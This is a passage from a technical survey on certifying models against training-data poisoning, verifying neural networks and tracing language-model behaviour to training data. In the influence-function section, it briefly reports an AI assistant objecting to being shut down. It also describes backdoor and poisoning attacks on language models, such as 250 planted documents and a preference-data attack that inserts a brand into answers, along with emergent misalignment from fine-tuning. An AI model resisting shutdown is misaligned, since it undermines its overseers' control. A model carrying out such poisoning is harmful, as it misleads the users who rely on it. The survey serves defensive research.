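*P* and *Q* are the two probability distributions, *Q/P* is how many times as likely an outcome is under *Q* as under *P*, and different choices of *f* give different measures of distance. The next step is to find the worst vote shares possible at that distance. If the leading answer stays ahead even then, it is certified.

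In the bagging example, 0.1% of the images were poisoned and the attack could move 9.5% of the votes. That figure assumes one poisoned image in a sample gives the attacker complete control of the model. Now suppose the attacker can move each image by a distance of at most 1, and the defence adds Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise with standard deviation 0.5 to every pixel. The noise partly hides the change, and the formula gives a limit of 6.6% of the votes. Noise with standard deviation 1 lowers the limit to 3.7% but makes the images harder to learn from.

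Earlier methods needed a new proof for nearly every combination of attack and noise. Rose and Oprea derive a bound for each source of noise and combine the bounds automatically. Their method recovers several earlier certificates exactly, as special cases.

In an experiment on 1s and 7s, certified accuracy against backdoors stayed above 45% with 2% of the training images altered. RAB, an earlier defence that adds noise without bagging, gave no useful certificates when more than 0.5% were altered. The advantage depends on the changes being small, since on the full set of digits, the certificates were nearly the same as those for unlimited changes once each image could move by a distance of 2. Label noise helped only on tasks with two classes. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, and they list the need to train so many models as a limitation.

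### Following every possible training run

All these methods change how the model learns. To certify an ordinary training procedure, a developer needs to know which models it could have produced under the allowed data changes. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) calculates bounds that contain the parameters of all those models.

The simplest version stores an interval for each parameter, from its lowest to its highest possible value. At the start each interval has zero width, because the starting parameters are fixed. At each training step, the method does the following:

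1. It calculates the lowest and highest possible outputs of each layer, given the intervals for the parameters.
2. It works backwards through the network to find the lowest and highest possible gradient for each example.
3. It works out how far the permitted number of changed examples could push the average gradient up or down.
4. It widens the parameter intervals to cover every possible update.

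Suppose a model has one parameter *θ*, which starts at 0. The loss is half the squared distance between *θ* and an example's value, and the step size is 0.5. There are four examples, with values 1, 2, 3 and 4, and every step uses all of them, but someone may remove one. The average gradient at the first step is −3 without the 1 and −2 without the 4, so *θ* is between 1 and 1.5 after that step. After the second step, the interval for *θ* is 1.25 to 2.5.

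The true range after two steps is 1.5 to 2.25. The interval is too wide because the calculation allows impossible combinations. The interval's lower end combines a starting value of 1 with gradients for a starting value of 1.5. The method certifies a prediction that holds whenever *θ* is above 1.2, but not one that requires *θ* above 1.4, even though that prediction is also safe. In a network with many parameters and steps, this excess width can build up until the interval is useless.

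The certificate assumes that the starting parameters, data order and settings stay the same, so it covers one particular training run. If an attacker can replace examples with anything, the gradients can be arbitrarily large, so training must clip them to a fixed range. The certificate then applies only to models trained with that clipping.

The same parameter limits show whether any permitted poisoning attack could change a prediction. They also apply to unlearning, which means removing a person's data from a model on request, where they show whether retraining without the data of up to *n* people could change the prediction. If every answer the system gives is certified not to change under such removals, Sosnin and colleagues suggest that the system might stay in service until it has received *n* requests.

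A certificate reduces the noise that a system must add to its predictions to protect privacy. Without one, the system must assume that a single person's data could flip any prediction between two classes, so the sensitivity of the prediction is 1. If a prediction is stable under *n* replacements, a measure called smooth sensitivity is at most *e^(−βn)*, where *β* can be as large as *ε*/6. With *ε* = 2 and *n* = 15, this bound is about 0.007. The certificate doesn't reduce the noise for predictions near the decision boundary, but in three classification tasks the method stayed close to noise-free accuracy at values of *ε* up to ten times smaller than the standard approach needed.

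The interval version usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. Sosnin and colleagues compared it with voting on MNIST labels, after reducing each image to 32 numbers. The interval version took a few seconds, while they put the time for 3,000 voting models at about 20 hours. Levine and Feizi's timings imply about eight hours, plus the time to learn the shared features. Voting gave stronger certificates in every test.

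Sosnin and colleagues also trained a network to recognize abnormal retinal scans, then retrained only its last layer with scans of a disease absent from its original training data. Each batch had 6,000 scans, half of them showing the new disease. Certified accuracy fell to the original network's level only when at least 600 labels per batch were wrong. Useful guarantees often required large batches or few passes through the data, and guarantees were weaker for tasks with more than two classes.

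### Exact answers for very small models

The intervals can be made tighter, but the calculation takes much longer. In one test with 128 training points and a ten-parameter model, Sosnin and colleagues allowed one flipped label and added up the widths of all the parameter intervals. The fast method took 2.2 seconds and gave a total width of 339.7, while an exact calculation took 54 minutes and gave 15.3. They trained a model for every possible flip and confirmed that each exact limit was the tightest possible. But the limits together still allowed some sets of parameters that no single flip could produce, so the certificates for predictions remained slightly too cautious.

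*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) removes this last gap by putting the attack, the whole training run and the test predictions into one problem. Mixed-integer programming looks for the best solution when some variables must be whole numbers and others can take any value. Each training example has a variable that is 1 if the attacker changes the example and 0 if not, and at most *n* of these variables may be 1. Equations describe every gradient and update, and the solver looks for the attack that causes the most test errors.

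The solver tracks the damage done by the worst attack found so far and a proven limit on the damage any attack can do. It discards groups of attacks that cannot do more damage than the worst one found. When that damage equals the limit, the answer is exact, so the method is sound and complete.

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues describe their method as the first sound and complete way to certify models trained by gradient descent against poisoning attacks. Meyer and colleagues had already found exact ranges for linear regression with uncertain labels. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues tested only models with a single linear layer, trained on 80 to 320 examples. On an artificial dataset of 100 points, the solver found the exact worst case within an hour for up to five flipped labels. With six or more, it ran out of time, but the bound it had proven was still a valid certificate. Earlier incomplete methods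 could not certify anything on datasets this small.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* also has an exact method, which is fast enough for larger problems. It covers only flipped labels and sufficiently wide networks, and the paper calls for similar certificates for networks of finite width.

### Comparing the certificates

| Method | Training data | Models | Permitted change | Result |
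|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 60,000 digits | 3,000 networks | Images added or removed | 93.4% accuracy, median radius 509 |
| Voting | 50,000 photographs | 50 networks | Images added or removed | 70.2% accuracy, median radius 9 |
| Voting | 39,209 traffic signs | 50 networks | Images added or removed | 89.2% accuracy, median radius 20 |
| Voting with shared features | 50,000 photographs | 1,000 linear classifiers | Labels flipped | 89.0% accuracy, median radius 392 |
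| Label smoothing | 60,000 digits | Linear classifier on learned features | Labels flipped | Under 60% accuracy, median radius under 200 |
| Bagging with noise | 13,007 1s and 7s | Thousands of classifiers | Small changes to training images and test input | Over 45% certified accuracy with about 260 images altered |
| Abstract Gradient Training | Retinal scans | Last layer of a small network | Labels flipped | Certified accuracy above the original network's up to about 600 wrong labels per batch of 6,000 |
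| Mixed-integer programming | 100 points | One linear layer, nine inputs | Labels flipped | Exact worst case for up to 5 labels |

The radii are not directly comparable. Nine arbitrary photographs may do more harm than hundreds of wrong labels. A radius of 20 also covers a larger share of the traffic-sign data than it would of CIFAR-10, because each kind of sign has fewer than 1,000 training images on average.

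### Training on web-scale data

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in a language model with 13 billion parameters by adding 250 documents to its training data. A plain vote would need at least 500 models, all in agreement, to prove that 250 added documents could not change an answer. Splitting the attacked model's 260 billion training tokens among 500 models would leave about 520 million for each. At the same 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train models with 26 million parameters, 500 times smaller than the attacked model. Training 500 full-sized models on separate data would take 130 trillion tokens, and every answer would require running all of them.

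If the threat remains near 250 poisoned documents as datasets grow, this helps the defender, who can keep the same number of parts and make each one larger. But documents may be the wrong unit, because one attacker can publish many. If whole websites were assigned to parts, the radius would be measured in websites, though an attacker can set up several of those too.

Interval methods don't need hundreds of models, but their bounds loosen as networks grow, and the published tests on images mostly retrain only the last layers of small networks. Certificates are currently more realistic for the later stages of training, where datasets are smaller. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) trains 20 copies of OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on separate parts of a dataset of human preferences between answers, then has the copies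 vote on each token.

### Between certificates and attacks

A certified radius of *r* means that no set of *r* or fewer changes to the training data can alter the prediction. If the smallest known successful attack uses *a* changes, the minimum number needed to alter the prediction lies between *r* + 1 and *a*. Better proofs raise the lower bound, and better attacks reduce the upper bound. On small problems, mixed-integer programming tightens both bounds until they meet.

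A failed attack can suggest that a certificate is too cautious, though it doesn't set an upper limit on how many changes a model can withstand. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* tested an attack that altered 10% of the preference data to insert a chosen subject, such as Starbucks, into the model's answers. For Starbucks, the attack succeeded 24.3% of the time against a single model and 1.6% against a vote of 20 models. A plain vote of 20 models can never certify more than ten changes, and the attack presumably made far more. The ensemble still resisted it, although a different attack might do better.

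The two ends of the range must also refer to the same training procedure. On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues could flip the predictions for half of the test images by mislabelling 35 training images chosen separately for each test image. Levine and Feizi proved that, for half of the test images, flipping any 392 training labels could not change their ensemble's prediction. Both results can hold because the first concerns an ordinary network and the second a vote of 1,000 classifiers that learned their features without labels. A developer who deploys the ordinary network can't rely on the ensemble's certificate.

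## Tests that alter the inputs of a finished model

After training, a model's parameters are fixed, but a tester can still change its inputs, for example by blurring an X-ray or adding a typing error to a question. These tests need no retraining, so a tester can run thousands of them.

A tester can apply realistic changes to the inputs and count the errors, search for the small change that does the most harm, or try to prove that no change below a certain size alters the answer.

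### Blur, noise and weather

CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, two common benchmarks for image classifiers, apply 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to ordinary test images. The corruptions include noise, blur, weather such as frost and fog, and digital faults such as JPEG compression, and they leave the correct label unchanged. The mean corruption error is the average error rate over all kinds and levels.

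In *A Validation Strategy for Deep Learning Models*, Nuhu, Kebria and colleagues (2025) tested several networks this way. AllConvNet, a small convolutional network, misclassified 6.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 31.6% of corrupted ones. Swin V2 B, a larger and newer network, misclassified 7.2% of clean images and 30.1% of corrupted ones on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Training AllConvNet with AugMix, a method that mixes simple distortions into the training images, reduced its error on corrupted images to 15.6% and raised its error on clean images only to 6.5%.

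### Several changes at once

These benchmarks test one corruption at a time, but fog, poor light and motion blur may affect a car's camera together. Testing every combination of three corruptions at six severity levels each, including "none", takes 6³ = 216 passes through the test set.

*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) runs only the 91 of these tests that involve at most two changes, then predicts the results of the other 125 with a random forest (a large set of decision trees) fitted to the first 91. It uses a forest because real changes often interact. If they acted independently, multiplying accuracies would be enough. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time on rescaled images, 80% on images with altered contrast and 70% on blurred ones would be right 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% of the time on images with all three changes. TestifAI also stops a test early once its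 running results settle.

Arif and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs, driving scenes, traffic signs and pairs of questions from the website Quora. For the questions, the changes were synonyms, typing errors and contractions. They ran all 216 tests for each task to check the predictions. Over 90% of the predictions were within 10 percentage points of the measured accuracy, but that count includes the 91 tests used to train the forest. The 27 combinations in which all three changes are at level three or above are a harder check, because none of them were used in training. The average accuracy predicted for that group was off by up to 10.9 points, although the abstract gives the aggregate error as below 7%. TestifAI needed 58% to 83% fewer runs of the model than full testing.

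The method works only if pairs of changes reveal most of what happens when three or four are combined. TestifAI can miss a failure that three changes cause together but no pair causes, so Arif and colleagues suggest running a few three-way tests. Strong combinations can make an image unrecognizable even to a person, in which case an error doesn't indicate a flaw in the model. Arif and colleagues tried to filter out such images with an automatic quality score, but some images were recognizable while others with the same score were not.

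### Searching for the worst small change

The effects of random changes to an image mostly cancel out. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose that each number affects the margin, the correct class's lead over its closest rival, with a slope of 0.01 or −0.01. Moving every number by 8/255 in a random direction typically changes the margin by about 0.02, while moving each one in the harmful direction lowers it by 0.96. A model can therefore pass thousands of random tests and still fail on a change of the same size chosen to cause an error. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) criticizes earlier research for this reason, since testers who sample at random can declare a model robust when they have only missed the points where it fails.

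Attackers find the harmful direction with the gradient of the loss, taken this time with respect to the image instead of the parameters. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, repeats one step:

*x′ ← x′ + a · sign(∇ₓL)*

Here *a* is the step size. If a step takes any number more than *ε* from its original value, the attack moves it back to that limit. As with searches for harmful changes to training data, a successful attack proves that the model is fragile, but a failed one does not prove that it is robust.

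### Proving that no small change matters

A network is locally robust at an input *x*, for a distance *ε*, if

*class(x′) = class(x) for every x′ with |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for all j*

Here *j* runs over the numbers in the input. For a correctly classified image, this means the margin stays above zero everywhere in a small box around *x*. No useful classifier can be locally robust at every possible input, because any classifier that gives more than one answer has a boundary between answers, and a small change can move an input next to the boundary across it. Verifiers, the programs that search for these proofs, therefore usually check one input at a time.

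The simplest proof uses interval bounds. Suppose a tiny network receives the change *x* to one pixel and computes the margin

*m = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)*

ReLU, the most common building block of these networks, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. If *ε* = 1, then *x* lies between −1 and 1, and each ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The margin is therefore at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which is too low to prove that it stays positive. The true minimum is 0.5, because *x* can't be 1 and −1 at the same time. Impossible combinations also make the intervals too wide in Abstract Gradient Training, where they contain parameters instead of inputs.

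Branch-and-bound splits the problem into cases. If *x* is between 0 and 1, the second ReLU is 0. If *x* is between −1 and 0, the first ReLU is 0. The margin is at least 0.5 in both cases, and together they cover the whole range, so the proof is complete. If the verifier had been unable to settle one case, it would have split that case again.

Leading verifiers bound each ReLU with straight lines instead of intervals. Between −1 and 1, *ReLU(x)* is at most (*x* + 1)/2 and *ReLU(−x)* is at most (1 − *x*)/2. The two *x* terms cancel, so the sum is at most 1 and the margin is at least 0.5, without any splitting. In larger networks the linear bounds are also loose, so verifiers combine them with branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into cases. Each ReLU that could be on or off can double the number of cases, and the general verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete.

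A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves robustness or finds a counterexample. In practice, it may run out of time before doing either.

### How much change each input can withstand

Testers usually fix *ε* in advance and report the share of inputs that withstand changes of that size. Bosman, Berger and colleagues object in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* that this hides how close the inputs are to failing. Images might barely pass at the chosen *ε* for one network but withstand much larger changes for another. The researchers instead measure each input's critical *ε*, the largest change for which the classification provably stays correct. The critical *ε* is 1.5 in the tiny network above, though plain interval bounds would prove robustness only below 0.75.

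The search for the critical *ε* runs a complete verifier at different distances. A proof at one distance means the critical *ε* is at least that large, and a counterexample means it is smaller. The search tries two distances at once because a single query can take up to an hour. A proof at the larger distance makes the query at the smaller one unnecessary.

They applied this to 12 networks that classify handwritten digits, using the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images and leaving out any that a network got wrong. Their main findings were:

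- The critical *ε* varied widely between images. For 11 of the 12 networks, the values were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which most values are fairly small and a few are much larger.
- An image that was hard to disrupt in one network was usually hard to disrupt in the others. The correlation was weaker for test images, and some images that were fragile in one network withstood much larger changes in another.
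- Training images were not significantly more robust than test images. With about 100 of each per network, small differences could have gone unnoticed.

Given the last finding, learning an image's label in training apparently did little to stop these networks from misclassifying slightly altered copies of the image.

Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training set, raised the critical *ε* in most cases. But finding one critical *ε* took about three hours of processor time on average, even for the digit networks. For some networks trained on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, complete verification took too long to give reliable distributions.

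### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers compare verifiers each year in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 sets. The problems include image classifiers, aircraft collision avoidance and power grids. Verifiers earn 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lose 150 for a wrong answer.

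The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD and then tries straight-line bounds without splitting, still solved 46%.

The 94% applies to problems that people chose for a competition, many of them on small networks. The two vision transformers, for example, have about 70,000 parameters each and classify only about 60% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. One of the harder sets uses classifiers trained specifically to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues report how α,β-CROWN did on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

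| Images | *ε* | Network | Accuracy | Proven robust and correct | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

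At 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network looks less robust than the standard one, but settling the unsettled images could reverse the order. The wide network's true figure lies between 60.3% and 74.6%, and the standard network's between 66.0% and 72.6%. At 8/255 there are few unsettled images, so the low figures reflect the networks themselves.

Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate, an early version with a known bug, did so 955 times, and α,β-CROWN did so once. The organizers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no such check for a claimed proof. They can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or the answer was known in advance. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that others can check. Rounding is another problem, because many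 verifiers analyze the network as if it used exact numbers, but it runs on rounded ones.

### Training images with unstable predictions

Nuhu and colleagues use changes to the inputs to find weak points in the training set. *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations* (2020) had already measured how often a model classifies slightly altered copies of an image correctly, and found that the weakest images often lie near the boundary between classes. Nuhu and colleagues look for such images among those the model was trained on:

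1. Make 50 randomly altered copies of each training image.
2. Give a copy a score of 0 if the model classifies it correctly. Otherwise, the score is the probability that the model assigns to its wrong answer.
3. Average the 50 scores, so that an image gets a high value if the model is often and confidently wrong about its copies.
4. Rank the images within each class and keep the highest, 10,000 in total for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 5,000 for the ImageNet subset.

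If a model gets 30 of an image's 50 copies wrong, each with probability 0.8, the image's value is 30 × 0.8/50 = 0.48. Nuhu and colleagues set the size of the changes at 0.22, near the point where accuracy falls to about 50%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is seven times the 8/255 used in attacks. However, random changes do much less harm than deliberately chosen changes of the same size.

They then apply the 15 corruptions and six attacks to the selected images, which are harder than ordinary test images. With frost, for example, AllConvNet's error was about 45% on the selected CIFAR-10 training images but below 30% on the test set. From each group of corruptions, they pick the one that raises the error most. For AllConvNet, these are frost, contrast, glass blur and Gaussian noise. Finally, they retrain the network on clean images, images attacked with PGD, and AugMix images that include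 the four chosen corruptions. They call the whole method REVa. The table gives error rates on test images.

| Data and network | Training | Clean | Corrupted | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AllConvNet | Ordinary | 6.1% | 31.6% | 53.1% |
| | AugMix | 6.5% | 15.6% | 24.1% |
| | REVa | 6.3% | 10.9% | 12.2% |
| CIFAR-100, AllConvNet | Ordinary | 25.1% | 56.7% | 66.8% |
| | AugMix | 25.6% | 42.7% | 46.9% |
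| | REVa | 25.0% | 34.8% | 29.2% |
| ImageNet subset, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 18.5% | 57.0% | 93.4% |
| | AugMix | 18.3% | 46.5% | 48.0% |
| | REVa | 18.6% | 39.4% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet subset, Swin V2 B | Ordinary | 7.2% | 30.1% | 83.2% |
| | AugMix | 8.7% | 27.5% | 55.6% |
| | REVa | 8.5% | 23.7% | 22.4% |

REVa had the lowest error on corrupted and attacked images in every case. On corrupted images, its advantage over AugMix was not statistically significant for either network on the ImageNet subset, or for two of the three networks on CIFAR-100. Part of the gain is unsurprising, because the corruptions that REVa adds to training are also in the test. Adding Gaussian noise reduced errors on other kinds of noise, but adding glass blur seems to have made AllConvNet worse at two other kinds of blur on CIFAR-100.

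The experiment does not show that the unstable training images were necessary. Results got worse when Nuhu and colleagues left out the four chosen corruptions, so choosing corruptions helps. But they did not repeat the procedure with randomly chosen training images, which might have led them to select the same four.

The results for attacked images look too good. With REVa, AllConvNet was trained against changes of up to 8/255, and its error under PGD on CIFAR-10 was only 8.3%. In the competition's table, networks trained for provable robustness to changes of up to that size withstand all of them on at most 37% of images. Such training lowers accuracy somewhat, and PGD can miss harmful changes, but the gap is still very large. Nuhu and colleagues describe the attacked images as datasets, so they may have computed the attacks once and reused them on every network. That would make the test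 easier, since Bosman and colleagues found that the harmful changes differ between networks.

An unstable training image is also not necessarily influential. The ranking measures how the finished model responds to altered copies of an image, not how leaving the image out of training would change the model. Unstable images may often be influential, because an image with few others like it has little nearby data to support the model's prediction, but Nuhu and colleagues did not test this. Some evidence suggests that images near the decision boundary matter more for learning robustness. In *BulletTrain*, Hua, Zhang and colleagues concentrated robust training on the small share of examples they predicted would help, and trained 1.7 to 2.2 times faster with no loss of accuracy.

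### Robust to one kind of change but not the other

The model in the ten-image hospital ignores the X-ray, so changing a patient's image cannot change the score, and the model is locally robust at any *ε*. But removing three of the four pneumonia images from the training set lowers every patient's score below the flagging threshold.

Conversely, a prediction can stay the same after many training examples are removed but change when the input changes slightly. Suppose a classifier takes one measurement from each patient and chooses the class with the nearer average. In the training set, 1,000 healthy patients all measure 0 and 1,000 patients with pneumonia all measure 10, so the boundary is at 5. Removing any 999 examples leaves both averages and the boundary unchanged. A new patient who measures 5.1 is still classified as having pneumonia, but lowering that measurement by 0.2 changes the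 classification to healthy.

The same gap exists in real systems. Levine and Feizi's certificates compare answers to the same image, so they don't cover an attacker who alters its pixels. Rose and Oprea's certificates cover changes to both the training data and the input. A verifier's proof applies to only one set of parameters. If a hospital retrains its classifier after a patient withdraws an X-ray, or even just with a new random seed, it has to verify the new network from the beginning.

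## Tracing the behaviour of large language models to their data

In pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage of building a large language model, the model learns to predict text from a corpus that can run to trillions of tokens. Repeating pretraining without one document would take about as much computation as building the model did. The linear datamodeling score tests many documents at once but still needs hundreds of retrained models, and Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, call it infeasible beyond the smaller language models on which researchers have already tried it.

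Most of the evidence is therefore observational. Researchers look for links between a finished model's outputs and its training documents without changing the data. Souly and colleagues did experiment on pretraining by planting documents, but only with fairly small models. Most direct checks on language models concern fine-tuning, because it is short enough to repeat.

### Influence estimates for large models

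In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, using EK-FAC to approximate the curvature. For a given answer, they looked for the pretraining passages with the largest estimated effect on its probability. As the models grew, these passages became related to the answer in more abstract ways. For example, when the answer was an AI assistant's objection to being shut down, the top passages for a model with 810 million parameters shared phrases with it, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise largely unrelated. The top passages for the largest model dealt with survival and human-like emotions in AI systems.

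This finding rests on estimates, because nobody retrained the largest model without those passages. If it holds, a search for shared words will miss much of the training data that shapes a large model.

Computing and comparing gradients for the training passages takes much of the effort in such studies. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, one passage's gradient has 16.8 million entries. The DATTRI-LLM library of Liu and colleagues often avoids writing it out. The gradient of a layer's weights *W* is a sum over the tokens of the passage:

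*∇L = Σₜ gₜaₜᵀ*

Here *aₜ* lists the layer's inputs at token *t*, and *gₜ* lists the gradients at its outputs. For a passage of 512 tokens, these lists contain only 4.2 million numbers. To compare two passages *z* and *z′*, the library can multiply the lists directly:

*∇L(z) · ∇L(z′) = Σₜ Σₛ (aₜ · a′ₛ)(gₜ · g′ₛ)*

The result is exact, but the formula compares every token of one passage with every token of the other, so building the full gradients is faster for long passages. For each layer and operation, the library estimates how much computation both methods need and uses the one that needs less. On the same hardware, it processed on average 3.2 times as much text per second as the fastest competing library. It can also record gradients during an ordinary training run without changes to the training code, so a developer could keep them for later investigations.

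The largest model in the speed tests had 110 billion parameters and ran on four graphics processors. But each run scored only 512 passages of 512 tokens, or about 260,000 tokens. A corpus of one trillion tokens is nearly four million times as large.

### Exact matches in the training text

*OLMoTrace* (2025) uses text search instead of gradients. It works with OLMo, a family of language models whose developers publish the training data. It finds passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. It searches trillions of tokens within seconds, and anyone can check a match by reading it.

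A match proves that the text was in the training data, but not that the answer depended on it. For example, removing one of 50,000 copies of a common sentence would not change the answer. The model could also have learned a fact from documents that word it differently, which the search would not find.

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, studied word-based methods on instruction data, including BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. BM25 often picked examples because they repeated the same prompt template. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that shared words alone may be a weak basis for attribution in instruction tuning, which aims to teach behaviour rather than particular texts.

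### Training on the output instead

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reverse the question by asking how training a model on its own output would change its loss on the training data. The influence formula suggests why this might work. If the measured quantity is the loss on a text *z′*, the influence of a passage *z* is *−∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)*. Swapping *z* and *z′* does not change this value, because the Hessian *H* is symmetric. A little extra training on the output should therefore change the loss on a passage about as much as the same amount of training on the passage would change the loss on the output.

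Their method, DABGO, has four steps:

1. Take a text that the model generated and make two copies of the model.
2. Train one copy for ten steps to make the text more likely, and the other for ten steps to make it less likely.
3. Measure the loss of every training passage under both copies.
4. Rank the passages by the absolute difference between the two losses.

Step 2 changes a parameter less if the model's performance on the training data depends heavily on it, which protects the rest of what the model has learned. The method scores passages without computing a gradient for each one. However, tracing each new text requires running both copies of the model over the whole training set, which would take a huge amount of computation for a pretraining corpus.

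Berdoz and colleagues trained two small models from scratch, one on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and one on 2 million tokens of old books. To score a tracing method, they trained the model for one more step on the passages the method ranked highest, then measured the percentage change in the probability of the generated text.

| Method | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 20 | Books, top 1 | Books, top 20 |
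|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 1.6% | 8.9% | 42.9% | 42.8% |
| BM25 (shared words) | 159.1% | 68.3% | 75.7% | 104.4% |
| Gecko (similar meaning) | 43.5% | 14.5% | 127.5% | 258.5% |
| TrackStar (gradients) | 3.9% | 10.3% | 61.7% | 60.6% |
| DABGO | 133.8% | 76.7% | 98.3% | 470.7% |

DABGO does best with 20 passages, but BM25 finds the single most effective Wikipedia passage. The test trains the model again on passages it has already seen, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing them. It also ignores the direction of the change, so a passage that makes the text less likely counts as much as one that makes it more likely.

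Berdoz and colleagues did test removal on the book model, retraining it without each method's top 20, 50 or 100 passages, at most 0.6% of the data. Removing DABGO's top passages raised the loss on the generated texts more than removing those of the other methods. This is the right experiment, but it covered only four texts and a very small model.

### Attributing a trait instead of one answer

An influence estimate for one answer can pick up incidental details. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and freedom-of-speech laws. Standard influence functions pointed to training data about legal terms and tax relief, which were unrelated to the violence.

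Kowal and colleagues therefore measure a trait, such as "evil" or flattery, instead of the probability of one answer. They start from the activations *a(x)*, the numbers that one layer of the model computes for an input *x*. Earlier research had found directions in these numbers that correspond to traits. If *v* is such a direction, the strength of the trait is

*f_v(x) = v · a(x)*

Concept Influence uses *f_v* as the measured output in the influence formula. For the revenge answer, it pointed to training data about criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

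They also show that two faster methods are rough approximations of it. The vector filter scores a training example by *v · a(x, y)*, where *y* is the answer in the training data. The projection difference subtracts the score of the answer *y′* that the model already gives:

*v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]*

Suppose a training answer scores 5 for evil and the model's own answer scores 4.8. The vector filter ranks the example as dangerous, but the projection difference is only 0.2, so the model has little left to learn from it. For 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, the projection difference 142 and Concept Influence 1,170, not counting the time to prepare the inverse Hessian.

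Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings by retraining. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets in which half the examples were bad: harmful medical advice, insecure code, extreme opinions or mathematical mistakes. Such narrow data can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. They removed the examples with the highest scores, fine-tuned again, and had another language model rate the answers for evil from 0 to 100.

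Removing the top examples lowered the rating substantially, and Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. The faster methods did well when the training data resembled the test questions, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes. Training on the whole insecure-code dataset gave a rating of only about 1, while training on just its most influential examples gave a rating about ten times as high. A developer who tested only the model trained on the whole dataset would have underestimated the effect that part of the data could have.

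The vector filter, which was the fastest method, also performed best on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, of which 2–3% are toxic. The model's score for following instructions rose from 38 to 67, and its rating for evil rose from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that the filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil rating of 0.8. But the filter only uses the original model to assess each example's content and doesn't estimate how training on that example would change the model, so its success is evidence more for filtering by content than for tracing influence.

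### Comparing attribution with simpler methods

The DATE-LM benchmark compares attribution methods with simpler alternatives on three practical tasks. The main alternatives are BM25, classifiers trained for the task, and Rep-Sim, which compares the activations that two texts produce in the model. Two of the attribution methods, Grad Sim and LESS, compare the directions of gradients, and LESS also accounts for the optimizer.

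In the first task, each method selects data for training. Jiao and colleagues continued training a one-billion-parameter model on the selected web text and averaged its accuracy over seven tests. At the later of two pretraining stages, average accuracy was 49.8% with random text, 50.3% with text selected by either BM25 or Grad Sim, and 50.6% with text selected by a classifier for educational value. Compared with random selection, Grad Sim needed 11 times as much computation and the classifier needed 7% more.

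They also selected data to fine-tune a Llama model with eight billion parameters for three tests, one each of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. Both gradient methods did slightly worse than the average of three random selections on all three tests. For LESS, the gaps in knowledge and mathematics were smaller than the differences between the random selections, so they may be due to chance. But these results give no reason to use gradients to select data.

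In the second task, the method must find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. Jiao and colleagues then made the task harder by adding conversations in which the assistant refuses a harmful request. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every unsafe example ranks above every safe one. Rep-Sim and the gradient methods used a Llama model with eight billion parameters.

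| Method | Type | Ordinary conversations | With refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|
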